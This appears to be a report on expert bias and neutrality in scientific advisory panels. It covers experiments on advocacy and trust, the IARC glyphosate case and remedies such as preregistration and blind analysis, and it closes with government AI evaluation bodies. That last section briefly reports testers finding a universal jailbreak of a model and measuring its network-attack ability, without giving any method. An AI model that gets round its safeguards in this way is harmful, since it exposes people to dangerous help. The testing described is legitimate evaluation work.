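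Prior beliefs influence technical judgment more when the data are ambiguous. In the immigration experiment, most estimates were close to zero, so modest changes of method could turn a slightly positive answer into a negative one. A large effect is harder to dismiss. Reviewers who strongly favored or opposed prasugrel would all have had to accept that more patients bled to death on it than on the older drug. They could still have disagreed about how many prevented heart attacks would make up for those deaths, which the trial could not determine.

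Free choice of method adds to the risk that strong views will distort judgment, especially when nobody else can see the alternatives. An analyst who can pick the outcome, the sample and the statistical model may try several versions and stop when one looks right, without intending to mislead. A reader who sees only the final version can check whether it is reasonable, but not whether the analyst chose it for its answer. Borjas and Breznau suggest that even ordinary limits on a researcher's time could have this effect, because people stop looking once they have a result that makes a good story.

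The main question before the Yaz panel had several of these features, since the studies disagreed and members had to give one general verdict. Wolfe and the doctors who prescribed the pills would have had much less to disagree about if the question had been narrower, such as whether a particular study had adjusted for patients' weight.

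## Do people trust experts less when they take sides?

Outsiders can't watch an expert weigh the evidence, so they judge her neutrality by her public statements, her employer, and often whether she agrees with them. They can miss real bias this way, or see bias that isn't there.

| | Outsiders believe the expert is neutral | Outsiders doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| **The expert is neutral** | A statistician with no stake in a drug, whose figures both its maker and its critics accept | Probably Sanjay Kaul. Senior FDA officials found no unreasonable bias, but Lilly had suggested one |
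| **The expert is not neutral** | William McBride, before anyone knew he had falsified his data on Debendox | McBride after the fraud came out and he lost his licence |

An agency that screens only for the appearance of bias will exclude people like Kaul while keeping people like the early McBride. Perceived neutrality also depends on who is judging. Lilly doubted Kaul's neutrality, while Public Citizen thought he was perhaps the member best placed to question the drug's risks.

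The research on prior views shows that actual neutrality is hard to measure. Researchers can measure perceived neutrality more easily by showing people a scientist, varying what the scientist says or does, and asking how much they trust the scientist.

### Backing a policy

John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2014 and published it in 2017. According to Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read a short biography of Dave Wilson, an invented expert whom the researchers presented as either a climate scientist or a television meteorologist. Each participant then read one of six Facebook posts, in which Wilson did one of the following:

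- reported that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million
- added the risks and impacts of climate change
- discussed the pros and cons of two policies
- urged action without saying which
- called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants
- called for more nuclear power plants

Only the call for nuclear plants lowered Wilson's credibility. The researchers noted that just over half of Americans polled in 2014 opposed building such plants. They also suggested that readers may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to expand nuclear power, in which case his apparent motive was as much the problem as his opinion.

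This was a mild test. Participants saw only a post promoting an interview, and they rated every version as more scientific than political, according to a team member's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

The effect of taking sides also depends on the topic. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, asked 2,453 American adults about a scientist who discussed flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. The scientist either gave information only, backed an uncontroversial solution or backed a controversial one. According to Beall and colleagues' *Correction* (2019), backing a controversial solution reduced credibility on flu (a coefficient of −0.38), made almost no difference on climate change (−0.01) and increased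 it on severe weather (0.26). Credibility depended heavily on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

Mild advocacy can slightly increase an expert's credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 adults in the Netherlands one of two texts about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one, a professor explained the effects on the climate. In the other, he also told readers to remove their tiles and said he had removed his own. Credibility averaged between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in every group and was slightly higher for the advocate, mainly because readers thought he cared more. However, readers who worried little about climate change tended to find the advocate less credible than the neutral professor, and the topic was less divisive than most.

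Van Sebille and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of Americans and Germans that is more worrying for evaluators. In it, advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, but not less honest or trustworthy. That loss could matter more for a drug reviewer than for a university researcher, because agencies appoint reviewers largely for their objectivity.

Scientists lose more trust when their advocacy is confrontational. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, first showed 491 Americans two environmental scientists, one of whom attended rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 out of 7) and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both scientists' messages about equally. In a second experiment with 636 people, the activist had organised street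 protests and had recently been arrested for trying to block freight trains. Confidence in the activist's findings averaged 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for a colleague who only taught and did research. Trust in the activist's whole field was also lower, at 5.13 out of 7 against 5.52. The losses were largest among people who already had little trust in science, but the arrested scientist's ratings stayed well above the midpoint.

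In an earlier experiment with 2,856 Americans, *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found that a scientist who joined a protest was seen as no less credible than one who endorsed it. Thürmer and colleagues point out that this comparison can't show whether either scientist lost credibility by getting involved at all.

### Backing a party

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how people react to learning this. In the summer of 2021, half of 4,260 Americans read a summary of the endorsement and the other half read about the journal's new page design. The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations.

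| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Asking for *Nature*'s article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 |

Among Biden supporters, only the first gain was statistically significant. Average trust in the journal's knowledge fell by about 0.27 standard deviations, even though the sample had about three Biden supporters for every two Trump supporters.

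The last row matters most in practice. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. About 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement had no detectable effect on participants' opinions of either candidate.

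Zhang measured these effects minutes after people read the message, so the effects may have faded later. *Nature* is also unusually famous, and a lesser-known journal that did the same might do less damage to trust in scientists in general.

Individual scientists also lose credibility when they take political sides. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized scientists*, asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate fictional academics with different political leanings. On average, respondents found the politically neutral academics most credible. The stronger an academic's political posts were, the less credible respondents found both the academic and the research, and the drop was largest among respondents with opposing political views.

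The effect differs by party. UnHerd (2024), reporting on an early version of the work, put the loss of credibility at 39% for strongly Republican scientists and 11% for strongly Democratic ones. Democratic respondents found Democratic and neutral scientists equally credible, while Republican respondents preferred moderately Republican scientists to neutral ones. A scientist with no visible politics is therefore the safest choice for a mixed audience, though neither party necessarily prefers such a scientist.

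These experiments agree fairly well. Scientists lose little trust by supporting a mild or popular policy, and sometimes lose more by supporting a disputed one. Visible party loyalty reduces trust the most, chiefly among people who support the other party. Kaul's abstracts on prasugrel were much closer to Wilson's posts than to *Nature*'s endorsement, so there is little reason to think the public would have trusted the FDA less for seating him. Sidney Wolfe's advice against taking Yaz was a specific recommendation on a disputed question, and might have lost the panel some trust among people who liked the pills.

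However, these experiments tested reactions to a fictional climate scientist, not to advisers with a vote, so the results may not apply to either man. People may expect more restraint from someone who has to rule on a question than from someone who only comments on it.

### What people want from scientists

For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Trust averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. People rated scientists higher for competence (4.02) than for integrity (3.58) or openness to others' views (3.33). Only 57% thought most scientists were honest, but just 11% thought they were dishonest.

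Most people don't object to scientists taking part in politics. 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in policymaking. About a quarter took no position. But these questions were about scientists in general, and someone can approve of a professor's advocacy without wanting an advocate to decide whether a drug is safe. Support was strongest among people who already trusted scientists, and weaker among conservatives and people on the right.

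That division is sharp in the United States. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of Democrats, but only 35% of Republicans, wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. Political differences also appear on hardly partisan subjects such as cancer. Wheldon, Tallapragada and Thompson (2025), in *Public Trust in Scientists for Cancer Information Across Political Ideologies*, estimated that 94% of liberals had high trust in what scientists say about the disease, compared with 71% of very conservative people.

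An agency can't close such a gap just by choosing experts who speak out less. According to the University of Florida's *Support for scientific funding doesn’t have to be partisan* (2026), distrust of bodies such as the CDC has less to do with ideology than with scientific populism, a resentment of scientific elites that crosses party lines. People who feel this resentment may distrust a panel simply because its members are experts.

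*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that a panel of US adults, surveyed from 2023 to 2025, viewed AI researchers more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. But opinions of AI researchers depended less on politics. If Zhang's results carry over, taking sides could therefore hurt AI researchers more, because the endorsement hurt *Nature* most among Trump supporters who had not expected it.

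### Does it help to declare an interest?

The National Academies handle strong views mainly by publishing them, which raises the question of whether openness gains or loses trust. Van Sebille and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Rabinovich and others in which people trusted scientists less when the scientists tried to persuade them. Trust fell because what readers got didn't match what they expected, and the loss disappeared when scientists were open about their motives.

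The rally-going scientist in Thürmer and colleagues' first experiment openly identified as an activist and admitted seeing little divide between research and politics. Participants still rated the scientist lower, but only slightly. The experiment did not include a scientist who hid their activism until someone exposed it, so the results can't show whether candour reduced the drop in ratings.

In Zhang's study, Trump supporters who had been certain that *Nature* had made an endorsement lost a third to a half as much trust as those who had thought it very unlikely. Advance notice may have softened the effect, or these supporters may already have trusted the journal less because of the politics they assumed it had. In the second case, disclosure only makes the loss of trust happen earlier.

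All three studies concern opinions and motives. None of them tested how people react to a list of an adviser's shares and fees, the information most official forms collect.

Disclosure works if it moves trust closer to what the expert deserves, which can mean less trust if the expert is biased. For example, a reader who learns that a drug company is paying a committee member has good reason to be more cautious about that member's view.

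### Whose trust does an evaluator need?

Nearly all these studies measure the opinions of the general public, few of whom will ever read a chemical assessment. An evaluator also depends on the trust of companies, politicians and other scientists, who look for different signs of neutrality.

The public mostly sees who the experts are and which side seems pleased. Some people are suspicious of any government connection. In *They never appear on TV*, a survey about well-known scientists in Germany and South Africa, one respondent distrusted such scientists because "they usually push government agendas." Another thought a panel would be more trustworthy than an individual, since experts can't fool their peers.

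Regulated firms know the subject and can read the whole report. They are likely to care whether reviewers understood their data, kept their secrets and treated competitors the same way. A drug maker that distrusts the FDA still has to hand over its trial results to sell the drug, but an evaluator without that power needs firms to cooperate. If a government office tests AI models by agreement with their developers, a developer that thinks the testers are hostile can delay or limit access, so the office learns less about the model. Yet firms also have reason to like an evaluator who goes easy on them, so their confidence is weak evidence of neutrality.

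Unlike the public, legislators control budgets and can demand documents. Many will hear about a panel only when someone complains, and they may judge it by whether its conclusions suit their party. House Republicans who thought the Academies' climate work was biased asked the White House to consider cutting off the organisation's federal funds.

Other scientists can check the work itself. *Advocacy*, a 2025 article based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes credibility with the public from credibility with peers and argues that only peers can assess objectivity by scientific methods. A cardiologist could have checked whether Kaul's analysis was sound, regardless of what Lilly said about him. Peers may share a field's blind spots, but of these audiences, only they routinely judge the reasoning as well as the person.

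No choice of experts will satisfy everyone. When the EPA deleted Deborah Rice's comments after an industry complaint, it addressed the manufacturers' objection but lost the confidence of environmental groups. An evaluator most needs the trust of the people who must act on its findings or supply its evidence. For vaccine advice, these are parents and doctors. For voluntary tests of AI models, they include the developers, as well as the officials and members of the public who would have to believe a favourable result.

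### Does managing appearances reward the loudest complaint?

An agency that removes experts because someone doubts them gives people a reason to express doubts. A company facing an unfavourable panel loses little by alleging bias, and its lawyers can search an expert's old articles and speeches for evidence. Patients who might benefit from that expert's scepticism rarely have anyone to do such research for them.

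Zhang's experiment suggests that the complaint can also create the distrust it describes. Trump supporters trusted *Nature* less because someone had just told them about the endorsement. A trade association that publicises a toxicologist's testimony can likewise reduce confidence in her, then cite that loss as a reason to remove her. Its complaint is evidence that the association objects to her, but not that she is biased or that other people would otherwise have doubted her.

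An evaluator nobody believes is of little use, even when its findings are right. *Nature*'s article on vaccines was no less accurate after the endorsement, but fewer Trump supporters asked to read it. Advisory committees are especially vulnerable to this problem because they can only persuade. *Science shouldn't be political*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Academic Ethics*, goes further, concluding that scientists should generally stay out of politics to protect their institutions' credibility, except in rare cases where the benefit to science outweighs the loss of trust.

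The reply is strongest for party politics, where the experiments found that taking sides reduces trust in experts, and where they can usually stay silent without withholding anything the panel needs. It is much weaker for scientific conclusions. Kaul had endorsed nobody, and staying silent would have meant not publishing his analysis of the trial. The experiments also measured only how much trust a scientist loses by speaking, not how much an agency loses by removing the scientist who spoke.

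## What can be done short of excluding the expert?

An agency that doubts an expert's neutrality can respond without excluding her. It can limit her role, include people who disagree with her, or have everyone agree on the method before anyone knows the result. It can also publish enough of the reasoning for outsiders to judge it. Cancer researchers, guideline writers, physicists and government auditors all use some of these measures, although researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

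### Letting the expert inform but not decide

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assesses whether substances can cause cancer. For each review, called a Monograph, it convenes a Working Group of scientists it considers free of conflicts of interest, who draft the text and agree on a classification. An expert who has useful knowledge but also a real or apparent conflict can attend as an *invited specialist*. IARC (2015) explained in its list of participants for a 2015 meeting that specialists did not chair the meeting, write text describing or interpreting cancer data, or take part in the evaluations. They could, however, read the drafts and speak. The 1992 committee proposed a similar role when it suggested that the FDA hear some experts as witnesses.

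#### Christopher Portier and glyphosate

In March 2015, a working group of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans. Christopher Portier, an American biostatistician, attended as an invited specialist. He worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, so IARC limited his role and posted the conflict on its website.

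The first of critics' three charges against Portier concerned how glyphosate came up for review. Alberta Farmer Express' *Scientists take sides* noted that he had chaired the 2014 IARC meeting that proposed topics, including glyphosate. IARC's director, Wild (2018), replied that the meeting's 21 members had recommended more than 80 substances, and that IARC's staff had picked the five for March 2015. A chair can influence such a list, but when it is that long, the staff make most of the choice.

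The second charge was about money. Domel, writing for the Texas Farm Bureau, quotes a letter in which Lamar Smith, chair of the House Science Committee, said that Portier became a litigation consultant within nine days of IARC's announcement. The firm that hired him was preparing to sue Monsanto on behalf of Roundup users. Smith also said that Portier had admitted in a sworn deposition to working with the same firm for months before he took on the IARC role.

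Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, defended Portier and disclosed that he had helped its work on glyphosate. The group had seen the contract and reported that he received the first draft on 29 March, 19 days after the meeting ended, and signed in early April. Portier told the group that his deposition was mistaken and that his contracts with the firm began only then. Wild wrote that IARC knew of no contract between Portier and lawyers over glyphosate at the time of the meeting.

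Both sides agree on the nine days but disagree about whether an earlier relationship existed. A sworn statement normally deserves more weight than a later correction made to a friendly organisation. But the correction fits the date of the draft contract, and the deposition, at least as Smith described it, doesn't show that the earlier work concerned glyphosate.

The third charge, that Portier failed to disclose his contract, is the best supported. In November 2015 he coordinated a letter in which 96 scientists urged the European Union's health commissioner to favor IARC's view over that of the European Food Safety Authority, which had found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. The letter did not mention the contract. Corporate Europe Observatory said criticism of this omission was justified, though it reported that he told European Commission officials about the contract in early December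 and disclosed it in a journal the following March. He also didn't mention it in emails to EPA officials in May 2016. He had billed the law firm less than $2,000 in 2015, but Monsanto's lawyers put the total at about $160,000 by June 2017. Portier said he hadn't thought disclosure necessary because he was acting as a private citizen. David Zaruk, a blogger who had attacked him, replied that this was hard to believe from someone with decades of experience in government science.

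#### Whether the limits worked

None of this shows that Portier changed the classification. Wild reported that nobody at the meeting, including the 16 Working Group members and an observer from Monsanto, had complained of undue influence. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the observer's report to the company, in which he gave his opinion that the meeting had followed IARC's guidelines. His opinion is useful evidence because he had good reason to look for faults.

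An invited specialist can still influence a group without breaking any rule. The glyphosate finding depended partly on tumours in laboratory animals, and a biostatistician's advice on how to test for a trend in such data could easily persuade people who know less statistics. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened, because IARC keeps drafts and deliberations confidential. Wild defended this confidentiality by saying that the US National Research Council does the same. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that the secrecy encourages groupthink and that IARC fails to police ideological conflicts. The second complaint doesn't fit this case well, because IARC restricted Portier over his advocacy role.

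The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, complained in 2019 that IARC relegates experts from outside universities and research institutes to observer status. Observers have much the same access as invited specialists, because both can read drafts and ask to speak. The titles still matter for appearances, since only "invited specialist" sounds like an endorsement.

In 2018 IARC convened advisers to revise its procedures, and they added a rule that addresses part of the problem. According to IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019), Working Group members must refrain from paid consulting and expert witness work on the topic until the final Monograph appears. Portier signed his contract before the glyphosate Monograph came out, during the period the rule would cover. But the rule as the report describes it applies to Working Group members,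 and he wasn't one. IARC could extend the rule to its invited specialists, whom it already knows to have conflicts.

### Putting method experts in charge

Panels that write treatment guidelines face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the doctors who know most about a treatment have often run its trials. *The vexing problem of guidelines and conflict of interest* (Guyatt, Akl and colleagues, 2010) describes a plan for the American College of Chest Physicians, whose guidelines cover drugs that prevent blood clots.

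The plan had three parts. First, according to Science Codex's *Conflict of interest in the development of clinical guidelines*, it placed equal emphasis on intellectual and financial conflicts. For example, the college counted authorship of a study that bore directly on a recommendation as an important intellectual conflict. Second, each chapter was led by a methodologist, someone trained to judge the quality of studies, who had no important conflict. Third, specialists with conflicts could help gather and interpret the evidence on a question, but only members without conflicts could decide on the recommendation.

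Unlike IARC's approach, this one works question by question. A cardiologist who had run a trial of one drug would recuse themselves from the recommendation on that drug and vote on the others. The panel keeps more of its specialists this way, but it has to track conflicts more carefully.

The college used the plan for the ninth edition of its guidelines, published in 2012. Ignacio Neumann and colleagues reported in *Chest* in 2013 that conflicted members' compliance with the abstention rule was low when they voted anonymously. An anonymous ballot protects members from pressure, but it also hides whether conflicted members have voted. The college could have had the voting software block those members. The finding matters beyond the college because many agencies rely on experts to restrain themselves.

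Method experts also have intellectual commitments. Gordon Guyatt helped to create GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence that initially rates randomised trials above other studies. A panel led by people trained in GRADE will probably apply it, and a toxicologist whose field has few randomised trials may see that as a bias. In the studies of therapy research, the size of the allegiance effect likewise depended on what the meta-analysts themselves believed.

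A methodologist can also miss problems that a specialist would spot. Someone who followed football closely, for example, would have been more likely to catch the faulty adjustment for players' clubs in the red card experiment. The panel therefore needs to hear from the specialists when it chooses its methods as well as when it interprets the results.

### Seating opponents together

The National Academies' balance rule is based on the assumption that people with opposing views will correct one another. Evidence from medicine suggests at least that a panel's mix of members matters. Andrew Hutchings and Rosalind Raine reviewed studies of health care panels in 2006 and found that members of a specialty were more likely to favour the techniques their specialty uses. A panel of surgeons will therefore tend to recommend more surgery than a mixed panel, even if none of the surgeons has published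 on the subject.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from courts. The D.C. Circuit assigns judges to three-member panels more or less at random, so researchers can compare panels without worrying that someone chose the members to suit the case. Richard Revesz studied the court's environmental cases in 1997 and found that the party of the presidents who appointed a judge's two colleagues predicted the judge's vote better than the party of the president who appointed the judge.

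The next year Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller tested whether mixed panels followed the law more closely. They used the *Chevron* doctrine, which at the time required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. When the doctrine conflicted with the majority's expected preference, panels with judges from both parties followed it about 62% of the time, compared with about 33% for panels with judges from only one party. Cross and Tiller suggested that a lone judge from the other party acts as a potential whistleblower, who can expose a departure from the doctrine in a published dissent.

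That explanation implies that one opponent may be enough to change an advisory panel's behaviour, as long as that person knows enough to spot a weak argument and has some way to publicise it.

The researchers could measure judges against *Chevron*, but scientific advisers usually have no such standard when they meet, so a balanced panel may reach a compromise between two wrong answers. Balance also depends on who decides which views to include, and an official can use it to justify adding people who know little about the question.

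### Adversarial collaboration

In an *adversarial collaboration*, scientists who disagree design a study together and write down beforehand which results would count against each side. A neutral party usually runs or referees the study. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea after years of journal exchanges with critics that he regarded as unproductive.

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of brain researchers, published a large example in *Nature* in 2025, a test of two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends mainly on the back of the brain, so activity there should stay synchronised for as long as a person sees a picture. According to global neuronal workspace theory, the front of the brain broadcasts information to other regions, so it should respond when a picture appears and again when it disappears. Leading supporters of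 both theories agreed on these predictions, and the consortium registered them publicly before it analysed the data. Laboratories not committed to either theory recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

Both theories got some predictions right but got others wrong that their supporters had called important. The researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain, and the front mostly did not respond when the pictures disappeared.

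The results did not end the dispute. Supporters of each theory offered reasons why the failed predictions were less damaging than they looked. In 2023, after the first results came out, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Still, outsiders have a public list of each side's predictions, which makes it harder for either side to claim that it expected the results.

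The project took more than five years, but the FDA usually has less than one to decide on a new drug. A smaller version would fit that schedule. Before the prasugrel meeting, the agency could have asked Sanjay Kaul and Eli Lilly's scientists to agree on which heart attacks should count as important, then had its own statisticians reanalyze the trial's results using that definition. The main obstacle is that both sides have to be willing, and a company whose trial has already succeeded on its own terms has little reason to accept a new test.

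### Committing before the results are in

*Preregistration* applies the same discipline without an opponent. Researchers publish the main outcome they will measure and their planned analysis before they see the data, so readers can tell whether they changed the plan after an unwelcome result.

The best-known evidence comes from large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun registering their main outcomes in advance. Other things also changed, and better ordinary care may have made it harder to show that new treatments helped. But the fall from 57% to 8% is very large, and it fits the idea that researchers who were free to choose their main outcome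 had often picked one that showed a benefit.

Psychology shows a similar gap. In a 2021 study by Anne Scheel and colleagues, 96% of ordinary articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of *registered reports*, which journals agree to publish on the basis of the study plan alone. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, which would explain part of the difference.

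Preregistration works only if somebody compares the plan with the paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and reported in 2019 that 58 had discrepancies serious enough for them to write to the journal. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, and two of the five published none. Government reviewers are well placed to make this comparison, since the FDA receives a company's plans before its results.

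Reviewers find it harder to commit themselves in advance, because they often know the main studies before an agency asks for their opinion. Kaul and Curt Furberg, for example, could still have committed to a standard of judgment. Before the meeting, an agency could ask every panel member to write down how many prevented heart attacks would justify one more fatal bleed. A member who then applied a different standard to an unwelcome result would have to explain why.

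#### Hiding the answer

In a *blind analysis*, people make their judgments without seeing information that could sway them. Physicists often add a secret number to their data and remove it only after they have settled the analysis, so nobody can stop checking for errors just because the answer looks right.

A Finnish team used a version of this in a trial of keyhole surgery for torn knee cartilage, published in 2013. The surgeons gave 146 patients either the real operation or a sham one. Before learning which group was which, the writing committee looked at results labelled only "treatment A" and "treatment B", then wrote and signed two interpretations, one for each possibility. The operation was no better than the sham, and the surgeons could not adjust their reasoning to soften that conclusion.

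Blinding can also change an expert's verdict. Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) used a DNA mixture from a rape case in which one attacker had accused another man. The original analysts, who knew about the accusation, had concluded that they couldn't exclude him as a source. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other analysts without telling them the background. Twelve excluded the man, four called the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original verdict. The original analysts might have differed from the others in some other way. The split among the 17 also shows how much analysts rely on opinion when they interpret such mixtures.

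Drug and chemical reviewers would be harder to blind. Any heart specialist in 2009 would have recognised the main prasugrel trial, even if the FDA had hidden the drugs' names. Some background knowledge is also legitimate, since a reviewer who knows that similar drugs cause bleeding should look harder for it. Blinding is most useful for narrow tasks that don't need this background, such as deciding whether bleeding caused a patient's death or whether a study randomised its subjects properly.

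### How auditors handle convictions

Government auditors have written rules about personal convictions, which most technical agencies lack. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), usually called the Yellow Book, applies to auditors of federal, state and local programmes. Its seven kinds of threat to an auditor's independence include the *bias threat*, the danger that "political, ideological, social, or other convictions" will lead an auditor to take a position that isn't objective. For example, an auditor may have preconceptions about a programme's aims that are strong enough to affect her objectivity.

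The standards don't treat a conviction as disqualifying. Instead, they set out a sequence:

1. The auditor identifies the threats to her independence.
2. She judges how serious they are, both separately and together. A threat is acceptable if a reasonable and informed third party would probably still conclude that she is independent.
3. If a threat is too serious, she applies safeguards that remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level, and documents both the threat and the safeguards.
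4. If no safeguard is enough, she declines the audit or ends one already under way.

GAO gives four examples of safeguards an audit organisation can use: consulting an independent outsider, having another organisation carry out or repeat part of the work, having an uninvolved auditor review it, or removing the auditor from the team. The removal example covers financial "or other interests or relationships" and doesn't mention convictions. It doesn't forbid removing an auditor for her convictions, but the other three safeguards suit that case better because they test the work itself.

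Auditors follow a separate rule when a threat comes to light after a report is out. They must judge whether the report would have been different without the threat. If so, they must tell the people who received the report, take it off their website and post a notice saying so. They then decide whether to redo the work. Under this rule, with no evidence that Deborah Rice had influenced the other reviewers, EPA staff would have had a weak case for replacing the report, and they would have had to announce the change at once.

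The Yellow Book also covers pressure on the auditor, which conflict rules for advisers mostly ignore. Its examples include cutting an audit organisation's funds and threatening to replace it because of its conclusions. The president's threat to the National Academies' funding would clearly have counted. Withdrawing under such pressure could do harm, however, because it gives the person applying the pressure what he wanted. Government auditors whom the law requires to do the work may instead finish the audit and disclose the threat.

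The system's weakness is that auditors assess themselves, at least at first, and the forensic experts showed how poorly people detect their own bias. GAO also leaves it to professional judgment whether a threat is "strong enough to affect" objectivity, much as the FDA left its staff to decide what counted as intellectual bias. The written record partly makes up for this, since a later reviewer can see which threats an auditor considered. Researchers have hardly studied whether the sequence makes audits more accurate.

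### Publishing reasons and dissent

The other remedies limit or test what experts do. Publishing the experts' reasons lets people outside the panel check them. When members of an IARC Working Group differ significantly in their interpretations, IARC's rules require the group to summarise the alternatives, the reasoning for each and how much support each had. Readers would learn more from that summary than from the classification alone, though IARC doesn't attach members' names to their votes. FDA advisers vote in public. Since the late 2000s they have voted simultaneously, so that early votes can't sway later ones, and each member then explains his or her vote.

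In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychological research on when having to explain oneself improves judgment. They found that people think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify how they reached it to an audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to drift towards it. If they have already made up their minds when they learn they must justify themselves, they mostly look for better arguments for what they already think.

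An agency should tell advisers at the outset that it will publish their reasons, and ask them to explain how they weighed each study. If it only asks them to defend their votes afterwards, they are likely to produce polished justifications. Advisers who review a drug rarely have a neutral audience, because its manufacturer and patients are often in the room.

Naming a panel's dissenters lets readers compare their reasons with their earlier work, but it also lets opponents single them out, as the records requests to the Academies' climate committee showed. A panel can protect its members by publishing the size of the split and the arguments on each side without names, though outsiders then can't check whether a conflicted member cast the deciding vote.

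An agency can combine these remedies and should choose them according to its problem. If only a reviewer's sincerity is in doubt, taking away her vote helps less than having someone recheck her analysis. If nobody doubts the analysis but the public distrusts the panel, better statistics won't help much. The table shows which problem each remedy mainly addresses.

| Remedy | Problem it mainly addresses | Main weakness |
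|---|---|---|
| Separate roles, such as IARC's invited specialists | Appearances | A specialist without a vote can still persuade those who have one |
| Method experts in charge | Choosing methods and reading evidence | Method experts have commitments too, and conflicted members may vote anyway |
| Mixed panels | Reading evidence and appearances | Someone has to decide which views deserve a seat |
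| Adversarial collaboration | Choosing methods | It is slow, and both sides must be willing |
| Preregistration | Choosing methods | It does little once reviewers know the results, and somebody must check the plan |
| Blind analysis | Reading evidence | Specialists often recognise the study |
| Auditors' threats and safeguards | Appearances and reading evidence | Auditors start by judging their own bias |
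| Published reasons and dissent | Reading evidence and appearances | Members may write reasons to fit a conclusion, and named dissenters may face pressure |

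## Why have government AI evaluators been accused of partiality?

An *AI evaluation body* assesses what AI models can do and what harm they could cause. Several governments now run one. Their testers mainly test whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. They usually get the model from its developer, often before release, and set it tasks such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. They also try to get past its *safeguards*, the measures that make it refuse dangerous requests.

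The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The testers also took six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak, which gets round the safeguards for any request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. It released the model even though the institute could not properly check the final version.

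OpenAI was free to do so because neither the British nor the American testers can block a release. Developers take part voluntarily and can ignore the results, so the results matter only as far as people believe them. An accusation of partiality can therefore harm these evaluators more than it would harm the FDA, which can keep a drug off the market.

### One US office, three names

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, housing it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency known for careful measurement. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in AI (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

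The center kept testing models under its new name. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the center had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

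An office that evaluates American AI but is also supposed to help American companies has a stake in how their models compare with foreign ones. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found shortcomings and security risks in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Lutnick presented it as evidence of American dominance. The finding may well have been right. According to Transformer, DeepSeek conceded in April 2026 that its next major model, V4, was three to six months behind the leaders. But a sceptical reader could ask whether the center would have published the opposite result. The US government had a similar problem with nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it both promoted and regulated the industry.

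### Paul Christiano and effective altruism

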